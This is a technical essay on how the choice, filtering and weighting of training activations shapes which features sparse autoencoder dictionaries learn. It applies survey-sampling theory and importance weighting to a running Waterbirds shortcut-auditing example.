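# How the choice of training activations biases the features that sparse dictionaries find

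## Sparse dictionaries and the points at which activations are selected

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal signals of a larger network, to break those signals into parts a person can read. These parts form a dictionary. Researchers train the SAE on only some of the signals the larger network could produce. They pick the text or images, discard some of the resulting signals and rescale the rest. Any of these choices can change which entries the dictionary contains, though people often treat it as a list of what the larger network represents.

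In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset by combining bird photographs with new backgrounds. Networks trained on it classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. *Just Train Twice* (2021) reports that 95% of waterbirds in the training set appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land, while the test set splits both kinds evenly between the two backgrounds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. With standard training, Sagawa and colleagues got an average test accuracy of 97.3%, but 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. This suggests that the network had learned a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but fails when conditions change.

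Suppose an auditor who knows none of this trains an SAE on the network and finds dictionary entries for beaks and plumage but none for water. The network does use the background, so the auditor would be wrong to conclude otherwise from the missing entry. Several quite different causes could lead to this mistake.

### Activations, features and superposition

An activation, in what follows, is the vector of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one token (a word or piece of a word) or one image patch. A feature is a property that the network itself represents, such as "this patch shows water". Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, survey the usual working model, in which an activation $x$ is a weighted sum of feature directions:

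$$x = \sum_i f_i w_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i$ is its value, which is zero on most inputs.

A layer with $d$ dimensions has at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions. A network that represents more than $d$ features must let some of their directions overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, because a readout along one feature's direction also picks up other features that are present. If features are rare enough, a nonlinear readout can suppress most of this interference. Shi and colleagues work through an extreme case in which two features share a single dimension. As the two features become rarer, a decoder that sets negative values to zero recovers almost all the variance of both, while the best linear decoder recovers half.

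Superposition is one reason why reading individual neurons works badly and why people train dictionaries instead. But a network does not always use superposition to store every feature. In the small trained networks of *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), when features are not sparse, the network gives the two most important ones perpendicular directions and does not store the others. When an auditor finds that a dictionary lacks a feature, the reason may be that the network never stored it, rather than a fault in the dictionary.

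### The sparse autoencoder

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, stated the aim of an early version for language models: for every feature direction in the network, the dictionary should contain an entry that points nearly the same way. The version below follows Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. An encoder turns the activation $x$ into a long vector $z$, and a decoder rebuilds $x$ from $z$:

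$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of $z$, together with its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, is a latent: the entry is the latent's activation value and the column is its direction. Training minimises

$$\ell(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

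The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes total latent activation, which encourages the SAE to use few latents at a time. A common alternative, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest entries of $z$. Either way, the SAE's capacity is limited by how many usable latents it has and how many can be active at once. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE, trained on GPT-4 activations, had 16 million latents.

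This loss has no term for meaning or for how the larger network uses $x$. The SAE minimises an average, which Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) write as $R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}[\ell_\theta(x)]$ in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, where $\theta$ stands for the SAE's parameters and $P$ for the distribution of activations. Gao and colleagues define the importance of a latent as its expected squared activation, which approximates how much it lowers the average error. For a feature present in a fraction $p$ of activations with typical size $a$, this is roughly $pa^2$. A water feature in 1% of patches is therefore a tenth as important as an equally large plumage feature in 10% of them, and if the SAE lacks capacity for both, dropping the water feature raises the average error less. Both $p$ and $a$ depend on which activations the SAE is trained on.

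### Where selection enters

Selecting activations starts with choosing a corpus. Cunningham and colleagues trained some of their dictionaries on about 7 million activations from the first 10,000 documents of the Pile, a large text collection. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) describes an SAE that was first trained on GPT-4o base-model activations from pre-training text, then fine-tuned on activations from the chat model processing chat-formatted conversations. The bird auditor also has to choose a corpus. General photographs, the Waterbirds training images and the evenly split test images differ in how often water appears and what appears with it.

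The sample also depends on which tokens or patches are kept. Gao and colleagues cut all text into contexts of 64 tokens, and they note that this may be too short for the most interesting behaviour of GPT-4. Such a sample misses any feature that arises only deep into a long document. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE with 24,576 latents on 100 million randomly sampled patch activations from the ImageNet-1K photographs. Their bird classifier, however, uses the final-layer vector of a separate summary token, so a sample of patches misses anything that the vision model represents only at that token.

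Ghosh and colleagues filtered out the start-of-text token and any activation more than ten times as long as a reference norm. Filters like these limit the influence of very long activations on the training error. Gao and colleagues found that, in most layers of GPT-2 small, activations at the first position are more than ten times as long as those elsewhere. Squared error grows with the square of length, so at equal relative accuracy, an activation ten times as long as the others contributes as much error as a hundred of them.

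Normalisation is a gentler way to deal with the same imbalance, and it comes in two kinds. The recipe in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) multiplies the whole dataset by a single constant, which preserves the activations' relative norms. Gao and colleagues instead scale every activation to length one. They point out that this makes all input vectors equally important regardless of norm, and they think the main practical effect is to give first tokens less weight. If the reconstruction scales along with its input, dividing an activation by its norm is equivalent to weighting its squared error in the loss by $1/\lVert x \rVert^2$.

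Researchers can also set such weights explicitly, by multiplying each activation's loss by a weight $w(x)$ that reflects its topic, difficulty or estimated effect on the output.

The last selection happens after training, when researchers decide which latents to examine. Cunningham and colleagues scored 150 dictionary entries for each method they compared. Gao and colleagues looked for safety-relevant latents by writing a prompt by hand, ranking latents by activation times gradient (a quick estimate of how much each one affects a chosen prediction) and reading from the top of the list. These choices change what researchers report finding in the dictionary, though not the dictionary itself.

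### Sampling and weighting give the same expected loss

Several of these choices are the same operation in different clothes. Let $p(x)$ be the density of the target population, the full set of activations that the dictionary is meant to describe. Suppose each activation's inclusion probability, its chance of entering the training sample, is proportional to $w(x)$. The sample then has density

$$q(x) = \frac{w(x)\,p(x)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{p}[w(x)]$$

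and the expected loss on it is

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[\ell_\theta(x)] = \int \frac{w(x)\,p(x)}{Z}\,\ell_\theta(x)\,dx = \frac{1}{Z}\,\mathbb{E}_{p}[w(x)\,\ell_\theta(x)]$$

Sampling activations in proportion to $w(x)$ and weighting their loss by $w(x)$ give objectives that differ only by a constant factor $Z$. Since $Z$ does not depend on $\theta$, the same parameters minimise both. If 1% of patches show water and the auditor samples them at ten times the normal rate, they make up about 9% of the sample. Weighting their loss by ten in an ordinary sample gives them the same share of the total weight. Importance weighting uses this equivalence in reverse. When activations are sampled in proportion to $w(x)$, weighting their loss by $1/w(x)$ recovers the original expected objective, up to a constant factor. A filter sets $w(x)$ to zero for the activations it excludes, so reweighting the sample cannot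 restore them.

Oversampling and loss weighting are equivalent in expectation but can behave differently in a finite training run. In a batch of 2,048 patches, oversampling would supply about 188 water patches, while weighting would supply about 20 and multiply their gradients by ten, which makes the training steps noisier. Anthropic also clips the gradient norm to 1, which can shrink those steps. SAE trainers commonly count a latent as dead once it has not activated for 10 million tokens. Oversampling water makes a water latent activate more often within that window, whereas weighting the loss doesn't affect how often it activates until the latent itself changes.

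SAEs trained on the same expected objective can still learn different dictionaries. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on random subsets of activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. Random choice ignores the activations' values, so $w(x)$ is constant and the expected objective doesn't change. For one kind of SAE on the language model Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of latents strictly matched a reference latent after 5 million activations, and 29% after 50 million. They prove that the dictionaries converge in the limit, but the proof assumes that training reaches the optimum and that the optimum is unique up to reordering. Some turnover among latents is therefore likely even when the weighting is unchanged, and a claim that a sampling scheme hid a feature needs evidence of more turnover than this baseline.

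### Weights on activations and weights on directions

A weight $w(x)$ multiplies the whole squared error of an activation, so it in effect changes how often that example counts but leaves the relative importance of the errors within it unchanged.

If a patch activation has a plumage component of length 10 and a water component of length 1, at right angles, then omitting plumage adds 100 to the squared error and omitting water adds 1. Weighting the patch by 50 raises these errors to 5,000 and 50, which leaves their ratio unchanged. Activation weights can make water matter more relative to plumage only if water also appears in patches without plumage, since those patches can be given more weight.

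A weight on directions replaces the plain squared error with something like $(x - \hat{x})^\top M (x - \hat{x})$, where the matrix $M$ makes errors along some directions more expensive than errors along others. A natural source for $M$ is output relevance, an estimate of how much an activation, or a direction in it, affects the model's output or loss. Anthropic sketched a relative of this idea, adding to the usual loss a term

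$$\beta\,\big|(x - \hat{x}) \cdot \nabla_x L\big|$$

where $L$ is the language model's own loss. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ points in the direction in which small changes to $x$ raise $L$ fastest. An error at right angles to it costs nothing extra, and an error along it costs the most. If the classifier's loss is sensitive to the short water component, a term like this can make water expensive to leave out even in patches full of plumage.

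Some evidence suggests that a lower relative reconstruction error does not always mean less harm to the model's predictions. Gao and colleagues found that SAEs reconstruct first-position activations with unusually low relative error. Yet in the layers where these activations have very large norms, replacing them with their reconstructions harms the model's predictions more than it does at other positions.

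### Four ways to find no water latent

One possibility is a dead latent, an entry that never or almost never activates. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die without countermeasures, and 7% in their largest SAE with them. A dead latent wastes capacity, and the auditor can't learn anything about water from it alone. Whether a latent counts as dead also depends on the sample, since a good water latent would look dead on a set of indoor photographs.

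A feature is missing when the network represents something, such as water, but the dictionary has no latent dedicated to it. This can happen even when no latents are dead, so counting active latents won't reveal it. The auditor needs evidence from outside the dictionary, usually from a linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the raw activations with labels for water. If the probe detects water but no latent or small group of latents does, the information is in the activations but missing from the dictionary. Testing whether the network uses that information requires an intervention.

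The dictionary may also represent water without having a single latent for it. In feature splitting, several narrower latents represent it together, such as one for open sea and another for lake shores. This is fairly harmless if someone notices it, but absorption is harder to notice. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a latent in a Gemma-2-2B dictionary that seemed to detect words starting with S. It activated on most of them but not on "short". A latent for the word "short" activated instead, and its direction included part of the "starts with S" direction. Removing that part also removed the latent's effect on the model's spelling answer.

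The sparsity penalty causes absorption. When one feature appears only in the presence of another, a single latent that carries both directions reconstructs the activation as well as two latents would, with a lower penalty. In the simplest case, with unit-sized features at right angles, Shi and colleagues show that full absorption lowers the expected penalty by exactly the fraction of activations in which both features occur, which depends on the sample. If an auditor's images show albatrosses only over the ocean, the penalty favors an albatross latent that also carries the water direction. Adding images of albatrosses on land removes the strict dependence that the argument relies on. In a related problem that Shi and colleagues call hedging, a dictionary that is too narrow can merge correlated features, perhaps "waterbird" and "water", into one latent.

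Finally, the latent may exist and work properly but never have been shown to the auditor. In the method of Stevens and colleagues, a user marks patches of an image, and the software adds up each latent's activations over those patches and shows example images for the strongest latents. An auditor who marks the wing and the beak will get latents for wings and beaks. The obvious next step is to mark a patch of the background, which needs no retraining.

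## What survey-sampling theory predicts, and where the analogy fails

Survey statisticians, who studied unequal selection long before SAEs existed, first ask which target population a sample should represent, because the same sample can represent one population well and another badly. The bird auditor might care about the activations the classifier computes on its training photographs, on the evenly split test photographs, or on the pictures users will submit.

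### What a dictionary is supposed to describe

Interpretability researchers disagree about what a dictionary should describe. Some treat it as a summary of the activations on a dataset, so common concepts should get latents because they are common. Others want features to be a property of the model. They accept an SAE that misses a concept because its training data lacked it, since the model's feature still exists and other data might reveal it. But they object if an SAE learns a latent for a concept the model doesn't use, only because that concept is frequent in the sample. Training the SAE on the model's own training data wouldn't remove this objection, because a model need not use every concept that is common there.

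Survey theory is mostly useful to the first group. Once someone has chosen a population and a quantity to average over it, the theory provides ways to estimate that average from an unrepresentative sample. It doesn't establish whether reconstruction error is the right quantity. The second group needs a different loss, perhaps one with a term for output relevance, or interventions on the model after training. They still need to choose a population, because a model may use water in photographs of birds but ignore it in photographs of boats.

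The target population can differ from the one that occurs naturally. *Construction of Weights in Surveys* (Haziza and Beaumont, 2017) describes surveys that deliberately give small groups of particular interest a higher chance of selection. Statisticians can then weight the results so that they represent the whole population. An auditor who oversamples birds on unusual backgrounds may prefer to skip the weighting, because a population in which such birds are common is closer to what the audit is about.

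### Inclusion probabilities and weighted averages

Let the target population $U$ contain $N$ activations, and let $\pi_k$ be the inclusion probability of activation $k$. When selection happens in stages, the probabilities multiply. If researchers draw one document in 1,000 and then keep a random tenth of its tokens, each token has an inclusion probability of 1/10,000. If they also cut every document after 64 tokens, every later token has an inclusion probability of zero. This is a coverage error, which Haziza and Beaumont note is common in real surveys.

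When every unit has a positive inclusion probability, even a very unequal sample can give an unbiased total. The standard method goes back to Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*. It divides each sampled value $y_k$ by its inclusion probability:

$$\hat t = \sum_{k \in S} \frac{y_k}{\pi_k} = \sum_{k \in U} I_k\,\frac{y_k}{\pi_k}$$

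Here $S$ is the sample, and $I_k$ is 1 if unit $k$ is in it and 0 otherwise. The average of $I_k$ over repeated samples is $\pi_k$, which cancels the denominator, so the expected value of $\hat t$ is the true total. A sampled activation with an inclusion probability of 1/100 counts as 100 activations.

The Horvitz-Thompson estimate is right on average over all possible samples, but it can still be far off on every one of them. In *The Circus Example*, Basu (1971) describes a circus owner who wants to estimate the total weight of 50 elephants by weighing only Sambo, an elephant of average weight, and multiplying by 50. A statistician insists on random selection, so they give Sambo a 99/100 chance of being chosen and each of the other 49 elephants a chance of 1/4,900. They draw Sambo, and the Horvitz-Thompson estimate for the whole herd is 100/99 of Sambo's weight. If they had drawn the big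 elephant Jumbo, the estimate would have been 4,900 times Jumbo's weight.

The Hájek estimator of an average divides by the sum of the weights instead of by $N$. When the sample is a single elephant, the weights cancel, so drawing Sambo gives the owner's original answer. Datta and Polson (2026), in *Inverse Probability Weighting*, describe this estimator as slightly biased but more stable, for instance when units with large values have small inclusion probabilities.

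For an SAE, $y_k$ is the training loss $\ell_\theta(x_k)$, and the two estimates of the average loss over the target population are

$$\hat R_{\text{HT}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k \in S} \frac{\ell_\theta(x_k)}{\pi_k}, \qquad \hat R_{\text{Hájek}}(\theta) = \frac{\sum_{k \in S} \ell_\theta(x_k)/\pi_k}{\sum_{k \in S} 1/\pi_k}$$

The first is unbiased for every fixed dictionary $\theta$. On any one sample the two differ by a factor that doesn't contain $\theta$, so the same dictionary minimises both. The choice between them affects the reported loss more than the learned dictionary. An exception is normalising the weights within each batch, which slightly reduces the influence of heavily weighted activations in batches that contain many of them.

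The weight has to multiply the sparsity penalty as well. If a trainer applies a weight $w$ to the reconstruction error alone, the loss on an activation becomes

$$w\,\lVert x - \hat x\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 = w\left(\lVert x - \hat x\rVert_2^2 + \frac{\lambda}{w}\lVert z \rVert_1\right)$$

An activation with weight 100 then has a hundredth of the usual penalty relative to its error, which favors using more latents to reconstruct it. BatchTopK SAEs have a different problem because they limit the total number of active latents across a batch, so the loss on one activation depends on the others in its batch. Weighting doesn't recreate the batch that a full sample would have supplied.

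### Selection that depends on the feature

Without weights, the sample's average loss is biased whenever inclusion probability is correlated with loss. For a sample of fixed size from a large population, Haziza and Beaumont's formula for the relative bias of an unweighted total is approximately

$$R_{y,\pi} \cdot \mathrm{CV}(y) \cdot \mathrm{CV}(\pi)$$

where $R_{y,\pi}$ is the correlation between the values and the inclusion probabilities, and CV is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Equal inclusion probabilities make the last factor zero.

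In SAE training $y$ is a loss, so the bias depends on the dictionary. A dictionary with no water latent has high losses on water patches. If the scheme undersamples those patches, the correlation between inclusion and loss tends to be negative, and the sample understates that dictionary's loss. The loss of a dictionary that reconstructs water well isn't understated in this way, so the bias favours the dictionary without a water latent.

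A large sample doesn't fix this. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derives an exact identity for the error of a sample average, which holds whether or not anyone selected the sample at random:

$$\text{sample mean} - \text{population mean} = \rho \cdot \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \cdot \sigma$$

Here $f$ is the fraction of the population in the sample, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the values, and $\rho$ is the correlation between a unit's value and its presence in the sample. From a large survey on the 2016 US election, Meng estimates a $\rho$ of about −0.005 for people reporting that they would vote for Trump. Even a correlation that small would make responses from 2.3 million voters only as accurate for estimating Trump's vote share as a random sample of about 400. SAE training sets often contain hundreds of millions of activations, but the corpora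 they come from are not random samples of a defined population of text.

### A worked example

Suppose 10,000 of 1,000,000 activations carry a water feature, and a selection scheme keeps 1% of those and 10% of the rest. The selected set then has 100 activations with the feature and 99,000 without it, so the feature's share falls from 1% to about 0.1%. This corresponds to a $\rho$ of about −0.03 in Meng's identity, and the 99,100 selected activations give about as accurate an estimate of the feature's frequency as 120 random ones.

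Suppose the SAE has room for one more latent, which could represent either water or a plumage feature of the same size that 5,000 of the other activations carry. In the full population, leaving out water adds twice as much to the loss as leaving out plumage. In the sample, 500 activations carry plumage and 100 carry water, so leaving out plumage adds five times as much, and an SAE trained without sampling weights should leave out water.

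Inverse-probability weights are 10 for the ordinary activations and 100 for the water ones. They restore the totals to 990,000 and 10,000, and leaving out water again costs twice as much. The price is extra variance. Little and Vartivarian, in *Does Weighting for Nonresponse Increase the Variance of Survey Means?*, give a formula that Kish published in 1992, in which weighting raises the variance of an average by a proportion equal to the squared CV of the weights. Dividing the sample size by one plus that proportion gives Kish's effective sample size:

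$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w_k\right)^2}{\sum w_k^2} = \frac{(1{,}000{,}000)^2}{99{,}000 \times 10^2 + 100 \times 100^2} \approx 91{,}700$$

By this measure, the weights reduce the effective sample size by only about 7%. But Little and Vartivarian point out that the formula is a good approximation when the variable that determines the weights is only weakly related to the outcome. Here the weight depends entirely on whether the feature is present. If the scheme keeps or drops each activation independently, the weighted estimate of the feature's share has a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points, the same as a simple random sample of roughly 10,000 would give.

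Weighting each of the sample's 100 water examples by 100 adds no new examples from which to learn what water looks like. As a rough illustration, suppose each water activation consists of a water component of length 1 plus other components with a total length of 10 in unrelated directions. Averaging 100 such activations shrinks the unrelated part to a length of about 1, so the average's cosine similarity with the water direction is only about 0.71. A uniform 10% sample would have included about 1,000 water examples and raised the similarity to about 0.95. An SAE can do better than a plain average, because other latents can account for part of the unrelated components, but it is still limited to the same 100 examples. These may also be less varied than their number suggests, for instance if all 100 patches come from five photographs.

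Statisticians sometimes trim large weights to reduce variance. Trimming the water weight from 100 to 30 raises Kish's effective sample size to about 98,700 but leaves water with only 0.3% of the total weight. Tuning the weights to raise effective sample size would therefore make the dictionary more likely to lose the water feature.

Full weighting isn't always better either. Haziza and Beaumont drew repeated samples of 50 from a simulated population of 1,000. The unweighted estimate had lower mean squared error when the correlation between value and inclusion probability was below 0.4, and the weighted estimate did when the correlation was 0.5 or higher. An SAE may have to learn thousands of features, each with its own correlation with the selection rule, so no single set of weights will be best for all of them.

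If the scheme had kept none of the 10,000 water activations, no weights could help, and the auditor would have to collect new ones.

### Where a dictionary differs from a total

Every unit contributes to a survey total, however small its value. But a dictionary minimises a loss under limited capacity, so a feature can end up without a latent even if representing it would lower the loss. If the auditor trained on all 1,000,000 activations, there would be no sampling error, but the dictionary would still miss the water feature if a third feature of the same size occurred in 20,000 of them, because the last latent would represent that feature instead.

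An unbiased loss can also have the wrong minimiser on a particular sample. Suppose water's rival occurs in 9,500 activations instead of 5,000, so that the full population only slightly favours water. Under the scheme above, with correct weights and independent selection, the rival would come out ahead in about 31% of samples, compared with about 12% for a uniform 10% sample. The estimated loss is unbiased for both dictionaries in either case, but undersampling water makes the estimate for it noisier, so the wrong dictionary is chosen more often.

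Surveys also start from a list of units, and nobody has a list of a model's features. An auditor can only weight activations by properties that someone can already detect. When inclusion probabilities are unknown but the size of each group is known, statisticians can use post-stratification, which scales each group's weights until they add up to the group's size. If a probe showed that 1% of all activations contain a water feature, the auditor could use it to restore that share in the weighted sample. But the auditor must already suspect that water matters, and the sample must include some water activations to weight.

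### When a random subsample gives the same dictionary

The theorem of Ghosh and colleagues covers the minimiser itself, which survey theory does not. They compare an SAE trained on $N$ activations with one trained on a random fraction $q$ of them. To measure the distance between two dictionaries $\theta$ and $\theta'$, they scale each latent's direction to length one, collect these directions in matrices $\bar D(\theta)$ and $\bar D(\theta')$, and reorder the columns of one matrix to fit the other as closely as possible:

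$$d_D(\theta, \theta') = \min_P \lVert \bar D(\theta) - \bar D(\theta')P \rVert_F$$

$P$ ranges over all reorderings, and the norm is the square root of the summed squared differences. They define a second distance for the encoder in the same way. For any fixed $q$ above zero, both distances converge to zero in probability as $N$ grows, under four assumptions:

1. Both runs have the same population objective, including architecture, preprocessing, sparsity mechanism, loss weights and population weighting.
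2. The average loss on each sample converges to that population objective, uniformly over all dictionaries.
3. Training gets arbitrarily close to the best possible loss on its sample as the sample grows.
4. All dictionaries that minimise the population objective have the same features up to reordering, and any dictionary with clearly different features has a clearly higher loss.

To prove this, let $a$ be the largest gap, over all dictionaries, between sample loss and population loss, and let $\eta$ be the amount by which the trained dictionary's sample loss exceeds the minimum sample loss. The trained dictionary's population loss is then at most $2a + \eta$ above the minimum population loss. Under assumptions 2 and 3 this excess goes to zero, and by assumption 4 a dictionary whose population loss is close to the minimum has features close to those of the minimiser. The features from both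 runs therefore approach those of the minimiser, and so approach each other.

Unweighted sampling that depends on the activations' values breaks the first assumption, and therefore the second. If an activation $x$ has inclusion probability $\pi(x)$, the sample loss converges, up to a constant factor, to the population loss weighted by $\pi(x)$, which generally has a different minimiser. More data then makes the SAE converge more reliably on the dictionary for the wrong population. For this reason, the theorem doesn't cover farthest-point sampling, which Ghosh and colleagues also tested and which favours high-norm activations. Weighting each activation by $1/\pi(x)$ restores both assumptions as long as $\pi(x)$ stays above some positive minimum, though the sample loss will usually converge more slowly. Where $\pi(x)$ is zero, weighting can't restore them.

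The third assumption concerns the optimiser, which sampling affects only indirectly, for example when large weights make the gradients noisier. In the example above, a batch of 2,048 activations would contain about two water activations on average, and one batch in eight would contain none.

Assumption 4 is a property of the population objective, and it's doubtful even under random sampling. If an optimal dictionary has a dead latent, that latent can point in any direction without changing the loss, so the optimum isn't unique. Excluding all of a feature's activations can create this situation by leaving the latent that would have captured the feature unused. Ghosh and colleagues also cite Paulo and Belrose, who found that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points learn substantially different features. So assumption 3 or 4, or both, can be far from true in practice.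 Ghosh and colleagues cite later work which found that the unstable features carry little reconstruction signal, though such features can still matter a great deal to a safety audit. That finding is consistent with many different dictionaries having nearly the same loss.

### Do importance weights wear off?

Some research seems to cast doubt on correcting a sample with weights. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with weights of up to 256 to 1 in favour of either class. Early in training, the weights changed the predictions. After 1,000 passes over the data, the weights had no clear relation to the share of test images that the networks classified as dogs. Byrd and Lipton also compared 17 differently weighted models, each a majority vote over nine runs. On average, 82% of these models agreed on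 the label of a test image. Among runs that differed only in their random starting point, 78% agreed.

These networks could classify every training image correctly, so they never had to get one image wrong to get another right. For linear classifiers on separable data, earlier theory showed that training with the usual classification loss leads to the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. That boundary depends on where the data points lie, not on their weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, formally explained this effect in deep networks. *Contextures* (2025) extends the negative result to weights that change during training, and finds that the weighted and unweighted models are too similar for weighting to help.

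In another experiment, Byrd and Lipton removed some examples of one class and gave the other class less weight to compensate, much as the inverse weights above are meant to compensate for the missing water activations. Removing the examples shifted the networks' predictions, and the weighting did not reverse the shift.

The same thing could happen in models with squared error, the reconstruction loss that SAEs use. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, analyse a simple model with squared error and enough dimensions to fit every label. Weights change the order in which the model learns to tell classes apart, but not its end state. They saw a similar pattern in a small image classifier trained on two common and two rare classes. Without weights, it separated the common classes by step 40 and the rare ones only at step 183. With weights, it improved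 on all classes together by step 70.

SAEs differ from these models because they can't fit all their training data. Leaving aside the bias terms, an SAE with $m$ latents has $2m$ vectors of parameters to reconstruct $n$ vectors of activations. For 16,384 latents and 500 million activations, that is one parameter for about every 15,000 numbers. Byrd and Lipton note that weights have a lasting effect on models with too little capacity. Their example is a straight line fitted to data from a curve, where the line has to be wrong somewhere and the weights influence where. Similarly, if an SAE can't represent both water and plumage well, its weights should still matter at the end of training. They should matter most for features that are close to being left out of the dictionary. If a feature would get a latent under any reasonable weights, heavier weights may just make it get one sooner.

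Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, study the ground between the two extremes, for linear classifiers with squared error and two bell-shaped classes. Let $\delta$ be the number of dimensions divided by the number of training examples, and let $\pi_+$ and $\pi_-$ be the shares of the rare and the common class. The weight on the rare class that makes the two error rates equal is

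$$\tilde\rho = \frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+} + \left(\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+} - 1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi_+ - \delta}$$

The first term is the usual inverse-frequency weight, and the second corrects for limited data. If the rare class makes up 20% of the data and $\delta$ is 0.2, the right weight is 7, while inverse frequency gives 4. When $\delta$ is above $2\pi_+$, no weight makes the error rates equal, so the rare class needs at least half as many examples as there are dimensions. The formula doesn't apply to SAEs, but its setting is close to that of the auditor's linear probe for water. If the same threshold held for the probe, 100 water activations in a layer of 2,000 dimensions would be far fewer than the 1,000 needed, and no weight would make its error rates equal.

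An SAE can also fit a small part of its data almost perfectly. With 16,384 latents, it could give each of the 100 water activations its own latent. If a trainer repeats those activations many times at a weight of 100, the loss on them may fall sharply without the SAE learning a general water latent. Ghosh and colleagues avoided such repetition by using each selected activation once. An auditor can check for this memorisation by measuring reconstruction error on water patches held out of training, since a general water latent would lower the error there too.

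## Synthetic tests of which features a limited dictionary drops

If a model has more features than an SAE has latents, some features will not get their own latent. Under simplifying assumptions, researchers can calculate which ones, and they can test these calculations on synthetic activations. They build these activations from features they chose, so they know what a perfect dictionary would contain.

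### The loss saved by one latent

Write an activation as $x = \sum_j f_j d_j$, where $d_j$ is a direction of length one and $f_j$ is the value of feature $j$. Assume that the directions are at right angles and that each feature needs exactly one latent, which reconstructs it perfectly and is silent when the feature is absent. Assume also that the sparsity penalty is negligible. The squared error on $x$ is then the sum of $f_j^2$ over the features that have no latent, and giving feature $j$ a latent lowers the weighted average loss by

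$$V_j = \mathbb{E}[w(x)\,f_j^2] \approx w_j\,p_j\,a_j^2$$

Here $p_j$ is the fraction of activations in which feature $j$ fires, $a_j$ is its size when it fires, and $w_j$ is the mean weight of those activations. The loss of an SAE with $m$ latents is lowest when the latents represent the $m$ features with the largest $V_j$.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, derive the frequency part of this rule. They treat training as choosing the number of latents $n_i$ for each feature $i$ to minimise $\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i)$, where $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss on feature $i$ when it has $n_i$ latents. If all features have the same size and need one latent each, the SAE learns them from most to least frequent until it runs out of latents. They make the right-angle assumption for convenience and note that real features violate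 it.

An L1 penalty changes the rule slightly. The latent's best activation value falls from $a$ to $a - \lambda/2$, and the reduction in loss per occurrence falls from $a^2$ to $(a - \lambda/2)^2$, a proportionally larger drop for small features than for large ones.

### An example with four features and two latents

In this example with invented numbers, an image classifier represents an object part such as a beak, a background shortcut such as water, a rare watermark, and a common texture that barely affects its output. The SAE has room for two of them. The table gives $w_j p_j a_j^2$ under five weightings. The relevance weights are 4 for the object part, 2 for the shortcut, 5 for the watermark and 0.1 for the texture. In the last column, the shortcut's weight is 0.2 instead of 2.

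| Feature | $p$ | $a$ | Equal weights | Weights of $a^2$ | Weights of $1/p$ | Relevance weights | Relevance weights, shortcut spread thinly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object part | 0.02 | 3 | 0.18 | 1.62 | 9 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Background shortcut | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Watermark | 0.001 | 4 | 0.016 | 0.256 | 16 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Texture | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
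| Features kept | | | Texture, object part | Object part, texture | Watermark, object part | Object part, shortcut | Object part, watermark |

With equal weights, the SAE keeps the texture, which is useless to an auditor, because it is so common. Weights of $a^2$ lift the watermark from 5% of the texture's value to 85%, but the SAE still keeps the same two features. Weights of $1/p$ cancel frequency altogether, so only size counts. (The inverse-probability weights of survey sampling do something else: they restore the frequencies of the original population.)

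Only the fourth weighting, which uses relevance weights, keeps the shortcut, and this result depends heavily on the weight the shortcut receives. If the classifier adds up faint evidence of water from many background patches, each patch has little effect on the output, even if the background as a whole determines the answer. With a weight of 0.2, the shortcut ranks last, and it would need a weight above 0.8 to rank above the watermark.

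The table also gives each feature its own weight, but a trainer weights whole activations. If every watermark in the data lies on a textured patch, the patches with a weight of 1,000 also contain texture. This raises texture's value in the $1/p$ column from 1 to about 2, which doesn't change the outcome here but could if the values were closer.

### A toy model that drops ten features

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained a small network to compress 32 features into 8 dimensions and rebuild them. Each feature was absent from 95% of inputs and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1, so all 32 had the same frequency and typical size. They differed only in importance, the weight on each feature's squared error, which fell by 10% from one feature to the next. The network represented the first 22 features well and almost completely dropped the last 10,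 each of which had less than a tenth of the first feature's importance.

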